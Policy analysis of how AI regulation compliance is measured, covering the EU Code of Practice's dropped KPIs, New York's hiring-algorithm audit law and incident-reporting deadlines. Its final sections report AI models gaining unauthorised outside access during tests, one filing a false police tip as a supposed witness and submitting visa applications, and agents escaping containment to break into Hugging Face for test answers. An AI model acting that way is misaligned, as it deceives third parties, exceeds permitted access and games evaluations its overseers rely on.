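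Another industry paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, made the stronger argument that requiring a percentage of engineering hours would lock in current methods, when the aim should be new techniques and tools that automate the work. If a company built software that did a month of its engineers' work in a day, its percentage would fall. The paper called for "outcome oriented" KPIs instead but did not propose one, and the outcomes in question include large-scale attacks, which everyone hopes will never happen. A third paper, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, said more bluntly that the KPIs "set perverse incentives" and would distract from real model safety. It gave no example, but KPIs 10.2.1 and 15.2 both fit that criticism.

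The industry was divided. ACT, a trade association for app developers, praised the drafters for including preliminary KPIs and asked for clearer rules and more support for small firms.

The drafters wanted KPIs to reflect differences in providers' size and capacity, partly by setting some targets at zero. A large company had to devote 10 percent of its research hours to exploratory safety work. A small company, or one that released only open-source models, had to devote none, even if its model posed a systemic risk. Brundage thought that even people who worry about crushing small businesses would struggle to justify this. A company can change or switch off a model it offers as an online service, but it cannot recall model weights it has released. The critique traced the problem to the AI Act, in which lawmakers wanted rules to be proportionate to risk and also gentle on small and open-source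 developers.

Brundage wanted one KPI scrapped and another softened, but he also thought that the lack of a KPI could be a problem. The draft asked providers to work towards giving more evaluators deep access to their models. Brundage doubted that this duty would get much traction, because it had no KPI "and no clear incentive to do more than the bare minimum".

Civil-society groups had other priorities. The chairs recorded in the second draft that some stakeholders strongly emphasised mandatory outside testing before release, while providers feared that this would become a system of prior approval. When the third draft appeared, COMMUNIA's *3rd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) called it "a mixed bag" and criticised its treatment of copyright transparency. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy group, warned that the draft moved further from the spirit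 of the Act on transparency and fundamental rights. These complaints bear on the KPIs indirectly, because people outside the companies can't check a percentage if they can't see the documents behind it.

### Why the chairs removed them

The only recorded explanation is a sentence in the third draft, where the chairs wrote that it "does not include KPIs and instead sharpened the reporting Commitments". The chairs did not say what was wrong with the KPIs. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) describes a more streamlined structure and the need to balance clear commitments with flexibility as technology changes, but does not mention the removal of the KPIs. The trade body techUK (2025) listed their removal as a major change in a reorganisation meant to remove redundancies.

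Everything beyond this is inference, and several explanations fit.

Lack of time is one explanation. The Act called for a finished Code by 2 May 2025, feedback on the second draft closed in mid-January, and the chairs had another 336 submissions to read. Turning 65 preliminary KPIs into ones that could withstand legal scrutiny would have taken months. But lack of time cannot be the whole explanation, because the AI Office can update the Code and could have added some KPIs later. The chairs had treated missing KPIs as work still to be done in the first two drafts, but ruled out KPIs for good in the third.

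Another possible explanation is pressure from industry. Companies attacked the KPIs in January, and the chairs deleted them in March. The chairs also loosened other provisions that companies had attacked, including some on copyright. But the technology lobby group CCIA still objected after the KPIs were removed. It told Euronews (2025) that serious issues remained in the third draft, and CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025) said the final Code "still imposes a disproportionate burden on AI providers". CCIA Europe (2024) had mainly objected to measures in the second draft that legislators had already rejected, such as mandatory third-party assessment. If dropping the KPIs was a concession, it addressed something that mattered less to CCIA than the scope of the Code.

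A third explanation is that the KPIs did not meet the chairs' own principle, which was to avoid unnecessary proxies and make KPIs robust against circumvention. Hours worked are a proxy for thorough testing, and 10.2.1 gave providers an incentive to trim their reports. The third draft kept the principle but applied it only to measures. This explanation fits the evidence well, but the chairs have not confirmed it.

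Many KPIs were also redundant. Measure 2.10 of the second draft committed providers to prohibit copyright-infringing uses in their terms, and KPI 2.10.1 was that the terms "include a prohibition of copyright-infringing uses". Deleting such a KPI loses nothing. Redundancy probably explains why the drafters dropped many of the copyright KPIs and some of the governance KPIs. It does not explain why they removed the numerical targets, which were not in the measures.

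The most plausible explanation combines these. The chairs had a few weeks to work through a large set of KPIs, many of them repetitive and some harmful, and companies whose signatures they needed had raised objections. It was quicker to delete all the KPIs than to pick out the good ones.

### What survived

The law firm Slaughter and May compared the two drafts in *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code* and found that the chairs had written some of the copyright KPIs into the measures and dropped others, while cutting the number of measures from eleven to six. The third draft kept the contact point for rights-holders and the ban on infringing uses, with an exception to the ban for open-source models. It only encouraged publishing a summary of the copyright policy, which had previously been a commitment with its own KPI.

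The third draft kept the safety duties but dropped the numerical targets. Providers still had to use "state-of-the-art model evaluations" and evidence that does not depend on the model, but the draft no longer required 80 percent of evaluations to be state of the art or two kinds of model-independent evidence. This is an improvement for the provider in the example above, because reporting four exploratory tests can no longer push it below a target. The AI Office instead has to read the evaluations and decide whether they are good enough as a whole. It still has to interpret "state of the art", the vaguest part of the old KPI, and outsiders no longer have a common figure for comparing providers.

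Reporting was supposed to take the place of the KPIs. In the second draft, signatories recognised the importance of reporting how they implemented the Code, and the third draft added that this reporting should be "regular" and go to the AI Office in particular. The chairs also added a Model Documentation Form, in which a provider records the required technical information in one place. A standard form can do some of what KPIs were meant to do, since it makes providers answer the same questions. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and civil society together, welcomed the form in *Shaping the EU AI Act’s Code of Practice*, arguing that documentation is most useful when readers can compare it across models. It also noted that there was still no consensus on the format or content of such documents.

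The final *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) dropped the KPIs, but one of its objectives is still "to enable the AI Office to assess compliance" by the providers that rely on it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and may propose formal updates based on experience. Article 56 still mentions KPIs, so a later version of the Code could bring them back without a change to the law.

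### The precedent of the disinformation code

The chairs had a model for including figures in a code, the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation, which their first and second drafts listed among the texts that had informed them. Large online platforms signed that code voluntarily. Under its 2022 version, they describe what they have done to meet each commitment and report set figures called service level indicators, such as the number of fake accounts they removed, often for each member state. The third draft, which dropped the KPIs, also dropped the reference to the disinformation code from the equivalent passage, though this may have been only an editorial change.

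The precedent shows that companies will report specified figures under a voluntary EU code, so the AI code's voluntary status alone cannot explain why it has none. But the platforms had an easier task, because they remove accounts and label posts in great numbers and their systems log each action. A frontier developer may release only a few models a year, and whether it evaluated them well is a matter of expert opinion. Even the platforms' figures can be hard to interpret. If a platform removes twice as many fake accounts as it did six months earlier, it may have become better at finding them, or there may be more of them.

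### What the AI Office has asked for since August 2026

Without KPIs, the AI Office has to ask companies for the information it wants. It sent its first formal requests to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, three weeks after enforcement began. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers in the EU, did not find them simple. He described them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

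According to Mätzler, the AI Office now expects a provider to have checked whether its model counts as general-purpose and whether it poses systemic risk, drafted its documentation, and appointed a representative. The provider should also have signed the Code or be complying with its three chapters in another way. In the requests, providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55, which cover evaluations, risk reduction, serious incidents and cybersecurity. The 49 discarded KPIs covered largely the same subjects.

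A request has some advantages over a KPI. The AI Office can ask about the particular model and follow up on a weak answer, and a company that does not know the questions in advance cannot arrange its work around them. The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and evaluation, and opened a channel for companies that build on a model to report problems. These give it ways to check a provider's account that were missing from the KPIs, which relied heavily on providers' own records.

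The drawback is that answers can't be compared between providers or over time unless the AI Office asks every provider for the same thing in the same form, and does so again later. Finding out whether providers evaluated their models better in 2027 than in 2026 would require asking the same questions in both years, and a KPI is largely a question that stays the same. The Commission has already found that it needs at least one number, the count of incidents it requested from OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026, but none of the 65 KPIs would have supplied it.

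## Can anyone calculate a compliance rate?

The EU dropped its percentages before any provider had to calculate them, so the best evidence on whether anyone can calculate a compliance rate comes from New York City, which has enforced a law on hiring algorithms since 2023. Academic researchers and state auditors have examined how well employers follow the law. They could count the employers that had published the required documents, but they could not count how many employers were required to publish them.

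### One set of facts, several rates

Local Law 144 covers "automated employment decision tools", which score, rank or screen people for a job or promotion. An employer may not use one in New York City unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the audit on its website and notify candidates that it uses the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, puts the maximum penalty at $1,500 per violation per day.

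Suppose the law covers three employers, all of which notify candidates. Employer A uses one tool and has an audit for it. Employer B uses four tools and has audits for three. Employer C uses one tool and has no audit. The middle column of the table gives four compliance rates for these same three employers.

| How to calculate the rate | All three employers | Without employer C |
|---|---|---|
| Employers that meet both duties in full | 1 of 3 = 33% | 1 of 2 = 50% |
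| Tools with an audit | 4 of 6 = 67% | 4 of 5 = 80% |
| Average score, with partial credit and equal weight for audit and notice | 79% | 94% |
| Average score, with partial credit and four times as much weight for the audit | 67% | 90% |

The first row counts each employer as one case, and the second counts each tool. B gets three-quarters of the credit for its audits in the third row and none in the first. The fourth row changes only the weights, which lowers C's score most because the audit is the duty C neglects. A lawyer would probably prefer the first row, since an employer that meets most of its duties is still in breach. A job applicant might care more about the second, which is closer to the chance that an audited tool will judge their application.

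Wright and colleagues (2024) point out in *Null Compliance* that the law does not specify whether violations are counted per tool, per applicant or per job posting.

The right-hand column shows the rates if C's lawyers conclude that the law does not cover its tool. Every rate rises by 13 to 23 percentage points, although C still uses the same tool without an audit.

### How employers leave the denominator

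Employers can fairly easily conclude that they are not covered. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way, including by a person. The law firm Fisher Phillips notes that employers can properly say they are not covered as long as human managers play the predominant role in the decision.

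Two employers could therefore buy identical software and have different duties, depending on how much their recruiters defer to it, which outsiders can't see. There is no formal procedure for challenging an employer's decision that the law does not apply, and the city keeps no public collection of audits.

Some employers leave the denominator for good reasons. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but avoided them for New York City jobs to comply with the law. The law evidently affected that company's conduct, perhaps more than the conduct of employers that bought an audit and kept using the tools. Yet the compliance rate excludes the company, just as it excludes one that deliberately misread the rules.

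The newer AI laws also leave some of these decisions to the firm. California's SB 53, for example, lets the firm decide whether a modification is substantial. A regulator that counts only the firms or models declared to it will tend to overstate compliance, because the firms most likely to be in breach gain the most from deciding that they are not covered.

### Why a missing audit did not prove a breach

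In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for the required documents from 391 employers, as if they were applying for jobs. The employers were a random sample from a list mainly of companies that had hired recent Cornell graduates, so the results are mostly about professional jobs. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages, and recorded anything that might be relevant. The researchers then removed the false matches and emailed employers to ask whether they had missed anything.

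They found audit reports from 18 employers (5 percent) and notices from 13 (3 percent). Only 11 had published both. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

The researchers declined to report this as 95 percent non-compliance because they could not tell how many of the 267 employers used a covered tool. If 200 did, 14 audits would mean a compliance rate of 7 percent. If only 20 did, the rate would be 70 percent. The numerator was also uncertain, because an employer can post an audit without being covered. One employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that its tool fell outside the law.

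The researchers called this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no evidence of compliance can't tell whether the law was broken. They listed seven possible explanations for a missing document. The right-hand column below shows how the law's requirements apply to each.

| Possible explanation | Is it a breach? |
|---|---|
| The employer does not use a hiring algorithm | No |
| It uses one but does not know about the law | Yes, if the tool is covered |
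| It has decided that its tool is not covered | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor or waiting for one | Yes, if it is already using a covered tool |
| It has an audit but has chosen not to post it | Yes, if it uses a covered tool |
| It sends candidates the notice by email or post | No, but it must still post the audit summary |
| It posted the documents where they are hard to find | Possibly, because the summary must be "clear and conspicuous" |

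The third explanation matters a lot because 23 of the 26 employers that replied to the emails said the law did not apply to them. They may have been right, but nobody outside those companies could check. Employers with something to hide were also presumably less likely to reply.

Some evidence suggests that employers hold back bad results. The audits report an "impact ratio", which is one group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most-selected group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, but US federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. In the published audits, all but nine of 386 ratios were above 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined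 to post it.

An employer with a bad result might well make that choice. Wright and colleagues calculate that a year of daily violations would cost at most $547,500, and a discrimination case could cost far more. But they say their data are only consistent with this explanation and don't prove it, since tools with good results would produce the same pattern.

A longer search found more audits but did not establish how many companies were required to have one, which is the denominator of a compliance rate. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, so the total depends on whether one counts reports or audits. About 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies had a published audit. An industry report had found that more than 98 percent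 of those companies use software to track job applications, but much of that software may not meet the city's definition, and the companies may not use it for jobs in New York. The gap between the two percentages is therefore a good reason to investigate, but not an estimate of non-compliance.

Gerchick and colleagues also found that employers and auditors often replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. They had to drop one report from their data because it disappeared before they had saved a proper copy. Anyone calculating the 2023 compliance rate today would therefore be missing some of the numerator as well.

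### One city, two sets of findings

The city's enforcement agency has legal powers that the students lacked, but it found little non-compliance in the 32 companies it reviewed, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper reports that the agency identified one problem. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the agency had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting.

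If the one problem the city found counts as one non-compliant company, 31 of the 32 companies complied, a rate of 97 percent. A rate is harder to calculate from the auditors' findings, because the auditors counted potential violations and one company can have several. If 17 different companies each had one, 15 of the 32 complied, or 47 percent. If a few companies accounted for most of the 17, the rate would be much higher. Also, no one has established that all 17 were breaches.

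Much of the difference probably comes from how carefully each side looked. The Comptroller found that the agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when deciding whether there was a violation. An auditor's independence, for example, is hard to judge from a summary on a website.

Neither result could be a compliance rate for the city, because the 32 companies came from lists by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union of employers that had already published audits. The lists left out every company that had published none, whether it was exempt or breaking the law.

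The agency replied that it did not believe there was evidence of widespread non-compliance. That may be true, but a missing audit does not prove a violation under this law, so such evidence will rarely emerge unless someone looks for it. The agency accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to set up a process for finding possible breaches without waiting for complaints, and it did not commit to fully investigating the 17 potential violations.

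### How to score silence

Researchers who assess AI developers face a version of the same problem, except that they usually know which companies to count. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, including commitments to test models for dangerous abilities and protect model weights. Apple signed in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes/no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each, giving 480 scores. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

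A company scored 1 if its documents showed that it had met the indicator, and 0 otherwise. A zero could therefore mean that the company had done nothing, had done too little, or had done everything required without disclosing it. The average rate of documented compliance was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent. The researchers acknowledged that only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish information, but thought it fair to judge such prominent public promises by public evidence.

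That rule is reasonable for encouraging disclosure and treats every company alike, but it is less suitable for estimating what companies do. OpenAI scored 0 on whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, which a company might sensibly keep private. If every zero is treated as unknown, the true average could be anywhere from about 53 to 100 percent.

Indicators that did not apply to a company caused a different distortion. Watermarking and related ways of marking AI-generated content had the highest average of any commitment, 92 percent. But the commitment concerned audio and images, and only eight of the 16 companies made models that produce them. The other eight received full marks even though the commitment did not apply to them. Among the companies that did make such models, the average was about 84 percent. In New York, employers outside the law's scope are left out of the denominator,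 whereas here companies outside the commitment's scope counted as successes. Inapplicable indicators could also lower a score, since companies that barely develop models could receive a 0 for failing to describe how they protect model weights.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify which companies each promise applies to. Commitments should also state what evidence would be enough, they argue, because vague wording made partial compliance hard to score. For example, one indicator was whether a company "protects children". Meta received the point for working with child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child sexual exploitation. The researchers had decided to credit constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them, but subtracting credit for the encryption would also have been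 reasonable.

Two of the researchers scored everything independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6 percent. Two people guessing at random on yes/no questions would agree about half the time, so 75.6 percent is roughly midway between chance and perfect agreement. The whole team then discussed the other 117 scores and settled on a final score for each.

The choice of weights changed the ranking. If all 30 indicators count equally, Google scores 77 percent and Microsoft 73. If the eight commitments count equally, Microsoft leads by 74 to 72, and the average for all companies falls from 53 to 49 percent. The ranking changes because Google did better on public reporting, which has seven indicators, while Microsoft did better on rewards for outsiders who report flaws, which has only two. The White House had not ranked the commitments, so neither weighting is closer to what the companies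 signed.

With only 16 companies, one entry can also shift an average by several percentage points. The paper's abstract gives an average of 17 percent for protecting model weights, but its table of results gives 23 percent. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which the text lists at 0 percent and the table at 100.

### When experts disagree about the same document

Even with better disclosure, assessing compliance would still require judgment. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) tested how far legal experts agree about compliance when they read the same evidence. The researchers used a language model to write 120 excerpts from the technical documents that a provider of a high-risk AI system might produce under the EU's AI Act. Each excerpt described a fictional system, such as one for credit scoring or supervising exams, and dealt with one article of the Act. A third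 of the excerpts were meant to show compliance and the rest a breach.

Six people with legal training took part, and three of them read each excerpt. They scored the probability that the system complied from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when assessors agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Alpha was 0.651, which they described as moderate and too low for drawing strong conclusions. In the worst case, a credit-scoring system judged against the Act's rules on risk management, the three scores were 1, 5 and 5.

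Two of the experts accounted for much of the disagreement. One tended to score about 0.9 points lower than the others, and the other 0.6 points higher. Without them, alpha would have been 0.786. A regulator could train its staff to reduce such differences, but until it did, a firm's result would depend partly on who scored it.

To turn these scores into a compliance rate, somebody has to choose a cut-off. Of the 360 scores, 111 were a 5, 43 were a 4 and 65 were a 3. The same scores therefore give a compliance rate of 31 percent if only a 5 counts as compliant, 43 percent if a 4 also counts, and 61 percent if a 3 does too.

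Assessors might agree more or less often in real assessments. They can normally question the provider's staff, which would clear up some doubts, but a real system has far more documents than a short excerpt. The experts included law students and graduates as well as qualified lawyers, and they had no court rulings or finished technical standards to guide them. Agreement should improve as those become available.

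Language models could apply one standard to every firm. The best model that Marino and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the experts' median score on 113 of the 120 excerpts. Another, o3 mini, scored 54 percent of them higher than the median expert did, so a regulator that used it would have reported an inflated compliance rate. Newer models may well do better than these, which are from 2025. But a model that matches the median may still be wrong where the experts scored 1, 5 and 5, because the median is 5 and the expert who gave the 1 may be right.

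### Correcting for inspectors' mistakes

A regulator can correct its measured compliance rate if it knows how often its inspectors are wrong. Suppose a law covers 1,000 firms and 700 of them comply. Inspectors visit every firm, catch 60 percent of breaches, and wrongly flag 5 percent of compliant firms.

The inspectors pass 665 of the 700 compliant firms (95 percent). They also pass 120 of the 300 firms in breach (40 percent), because they miss the problem. Altogether 785 firms pass, so the measured compliance rate is 78.5 percent when the true rate is 70 percent. In symbols,

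*m = pa + (1 − p)b*

where *m* is the measured rate, *p* is the true rate, *a* is the share of compliant firms that pass and *b* is the share of firms in breach that pass. Solving for the true rate gives

*p = (m − b) ÷ (a − b)*

With the figures above, this is (0.785 − 0.40) ÷ (0.95 − 0.40) = 0.385 ÷ 0.55 = 0.70, the true rate. The formula works because inspectors would pass 40 percent of firms if every firm were in breach and 95 percent if every firm complied. The measured rate has to fall between those two figures, and 78.5 is 70 percent of the way from 40 to 95. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

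The correction depends on accurate error rates. If inspectors catch 60 percent of breaches but the regulator believes they catch 80 percent, the formula gives a compliance rate of 78 percent, compared with 53 percent if it believes they catch 40 percent. To find the true catch rate, the regulator needs a more thorough team to re-inspect some of the firms, including firms that passed. But members of that team may disagree with each other, as the legal experts did.

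The Comptroller's review in New York was a re-inspection of this kind, and it suggests that the city's error rate may have been too high to correct for. If all 17 potential violations were real and included the one the city found, the city caught about 6 percent of them. Suppose its inspectors also wrongly flagged 5 percent of compliant firms. They would then pass 94 percent of firms in breach and 95 percent of compliant ones, so the measured compliance rate would be between 94 and 95 percent whether every firm complied or none did. A half-point error in the measured rate would move the corrected rate by 50 points.

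The two kinds of mistake also have different consequences. Marino and Lane observe that wrongly failing a compliant AI system can lead its owner to make unnecessary repairs, which might put the system in breach. An agency that tries to catch more breaches by flagging every doubtful case will wrongly fail more compliant systems, and it then needs to measure both error rates again.

Better inspections can make compliance appear to fall. If the inspectors in the example improved and caught 90 percent of breaches, the measured rate would drop from 78.5 to 69.5 percent, although the same 700 firms complied. New York may face this problem soon. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the city's enforcement agency now has more money and staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, and that algorithmic decision-making is one of its priorities. If the agency finds more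 violations of Local Law 144 in 2027 than it did in 2024, that will be weak evidence that employers have become less careful.

### Suspects and samples

The correction assumes that inspectors visited every firm or chose firms at random. Most regulators do neither, because they prefer to inspect firms where they expect to find breaches. Suppose the regulator of the same 1,000 firms inspects 50 of them after tips and finds 40 in breach. Even if its inspectors make no mistakes, the compliance rate among inspected firms is 20 percent, while the rate among all firms is 70 percent.

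The formula can't fix this, because it corrects only mistakes about the firms that inspectors visited. To get from 20 percent to 70 percent, the regulator would have to know how much more likely a firm in breach was to be inspected than a compliant one. It could work that out only if it already knew how many firms were in breach.

Tips also depend on whether people can send them. New York's agency relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75 percent of the calls never reached the agency, according to DLA Piper. Timko and Schmidt report that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. The low number of complaints in those years is therefore very weak evidence about whether employers complied. Candidates also may not know that a tool assessed them, particularly if the employer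 failed to notify them.

A random sample avoids these problems because every firm has a known chance of selection. If 70 percent of a random sample of 400 firms comply, the rate for a large population is probably within about 4.5 percentage points of that, leaving aside inspectors' mistakes. The regulator would still catch more offenders per visit by following tips, so it might assign most of its inspectors to tips and a few to a random sample.

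Random sampling normally requires a list of the firms that the law covers, which New York does not have. But the city could sample from all employers and ask whether they use a covered tool. The share that do would itself be useful to know. Wright and colleagues understood that the law gave the agency no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller's staff concluded that it could act without a complaint and rarely did. WilmerHale notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas. The agency may therefore be able to estimate the denominator that the students could not, if it is willing to ask a few hundred employers how they use their software.

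Sampling makes little sense for the developers of the most advanced AI models. If a law covers ten of them, a regulator that inspected a random five would save some work but learn nothing about the other five, any of which could develop a model that causes a disaster. It should inspect all ten. That eliminates sampling error, but each company accounts for ten percentage points of the compliance rate, so a fall from 90 to 80 percent may mean only that one firm published a report late. Even among the 29 signatories of the EU's Code of Practice in February 2026, one company would move the rate by more than three points.

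A rate for so few companies also treats very different ones as equal. If nine small developers comply and a tenth, with most of the users, does not, the compliance rate is still 90 percent. Weighting by users would fix that, but it would play down little-used models, which can still be dangerous if somebody steals their weights. With ten companies, a regulator doesn't need an average. Wang and colleagues published a grid of every company and every indicator, with a reason for each score, and a regulator could do the same for each developer and each legal duty.

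## What do incident counts and response times show?

A company can count and time only the incidents it finds, so both its incident count and its response times depend on how thoroughly it searches for them.

"Response time" can mean the interval between any two of five events: the incident occurs, someone detects it, someone recognises that the law requires a report, the company sends the report, and the company repairs the fault. A company that measures from detection to report can truthfully claim a response time of two days for an incident that went unnoticed for a year. The measure suits ambulance services better because a phone call marks the start, whereas an AI developer often has to find incidents in its own logs.

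Recognizing an incident can take longer than detecting it. An engineer who notices strange network traffic may need weeks to establish that a model caused it, and the company's lawyers may need even longer to decide whether it meets a legal threshold. The company may repair the problem before reporting it, or the repair may fail and have to be redone.

### When the legal clocks start

A reporting clock is the legal time limit for reporting an incident, together with the event that starts the countdown. The main rules differ on both.

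| Rule | What a company must report | What starts the clock | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 (general-purpose models with systemic risk) | Serious incidents: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental-rights obligations, serious harm to property or the environment | Not specified | "Without undue delay" |
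| AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | The same outcomes | The provider becomes aware of the incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| Code of Practice | The same outcomes, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | The signatory becomes aware that its model was involved | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for cybersecurity breaches; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
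| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incidents, defined as in SB 53 | The developer determines that an incident has occurred | 72 hours |

Article 73 will matter little before December 2027, when the first of the postponed high-risk duties begin. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that the Commission's guidance on the article also covers malfunctions that lead indirectly to one of the listed outcomes, which makes the threshold wider and harder to apply. The Commission has published a reporting template for general-purpose models, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The template should make reports easier to compare, but Article 55 still does not set a reporting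 deadline in days.

Every fixed time limit starts when the company knows something, so a company that doesn't monitor its models will rarely be late. What the company has to know varies between laws. Suppose an engineer sees suspicious logs on 1 March and the company concludes on 20 March that they show a critical safety incident. New York's deadline would be 23 March. California's would be 16 March if "discovering" the incident means seeing the logs, and 4 April if it means reaching the conclusion. New York's report could therefore be due before or after California's, even though New York's time limit is shorter.

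### How better detection can lengthen response times

Two firms each have ten incidents in a year. Firm A finds only four of them and reports each one two days after it happened. Firm B finds all ten. It reports four after two days and the other six, which were harder to find, after 30 days. Its average reporting time is (4 × 2 + 6 × 30) ÷ 10 = 18.8 days, compared with two days for Firm A.

| Indicator | Firm A | Firm B |
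|---|---|---|
| Number of incidents reported | 4 | 10 |
| Average time from incident to report | 2 days | 18.8 days |
| Share of reported incidents that the firm reported within 5 days | 100% | 40% |
| Share of all incidents that the firm reported within 30 days | 40% | 100% |

Firm B was as fast as Firm A on the four easy incidents and also found six that Firm A missed, but it looks worse in each of the first three rows. Using the median does not fix this, because Firm B's median is 30 days. Only the last row reflects Firm B's better detection, and nobody can calculate that row without knowing about the incidents Firm A never found.

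Firm A's average is also provisional. If its six missing incidents are found a year after they happened, its average rises from 2 days to (4 × 2 + 6 × 365) ÷ 10 = 219.8 days. An average for 2026 that a regulator publishes in January 2027 will leave out the incidents that take longest to find, so recent years will tend to look better than they were.

Measuring response time from detection would avoid penalising Firm B for discovering incidents slowly. If both firms report within a day of finding an incident, both average less than a day. This would fairly measure how promptly they report, but it would not show that Firm A misses most of its incidents.

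Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, stopped its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July 2026 and the next day identified three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The earliest of the three dated from April, according to Virtualization Review's *Now Claude AI Goes Rogue* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but that the scan missed a set of test runs that also had internet access. In August the company found that set, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

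The second discovery raised the count from three to four and the longest detection delay from about three months to about seven. If Anthropic had stopped looking after July, both figures would have been better. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the search found no other case as severe. This is much stronger evidence than the first scan gave, although it depends on the first stage flagging the right transcripts and on Claude recognising misconduct by other Claude models.

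### The false police tip

A smaller incident shows how much two honestly reported response times can differ. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it make up and carry out tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model filled in the form as though it were a witness and wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the page contained no description.

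Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September. The company told the police on 7 October and published a report two days later. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found the tip in the site's records, where a filter had marked it as spam, and confirmed that they had never received it.

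| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| From the tip to its detection | 72 days |
| From detection to telling the police | 9 days |
| From the tip to telling the police | 81 days |

The police called the delay of more than two months in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Most of that time passed before the tip was detected. An indicator that counted only from discovery would record nine days, well within SB 53's 15-day limit if the law applied.

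SB 53 probably doesn't apply, because nobody was hurt and its clause on deception covers a model that deceives its developer, while this one deceived the police. The tip also caused none of the harms in the AI Act's definition. An incident that a police force publicly condemned would therefore be missing from both laws' incident counts and from any response times based on them.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. That seems right, but in this case it was partly because a spam filter stopped the tip. If the tip had reached a detective, the same model behaviour could have misdirected a murder inquiry. A count based on harm would therefore have treated two identical failures differently.

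The date of the fix is also unclear. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour. This stopped further cases during evaluations, but the company was still changing its training to make them less likely.

Anthropic also told the State Department on 8 October that a model under test had submitted 19 visa applications in August and one in May, none of which the department processed. The White House's AI task force responded by declaring that all AI companies must disclose and remedy security incidents (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). Its statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement. The task force has since urged agencies to limit the liability of companies that report critical incidents (Emergent, *White House Eases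 AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*). If this works, the number of reports will rise even if the number of incidents does not.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models were supposed to work without internet access, but they got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

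| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees AI agents exchanging messages on an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after the agents' activity causes an outage |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the affected service; agents regain internet access and recreate the message board |
| 11 July | Agents run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers |
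| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
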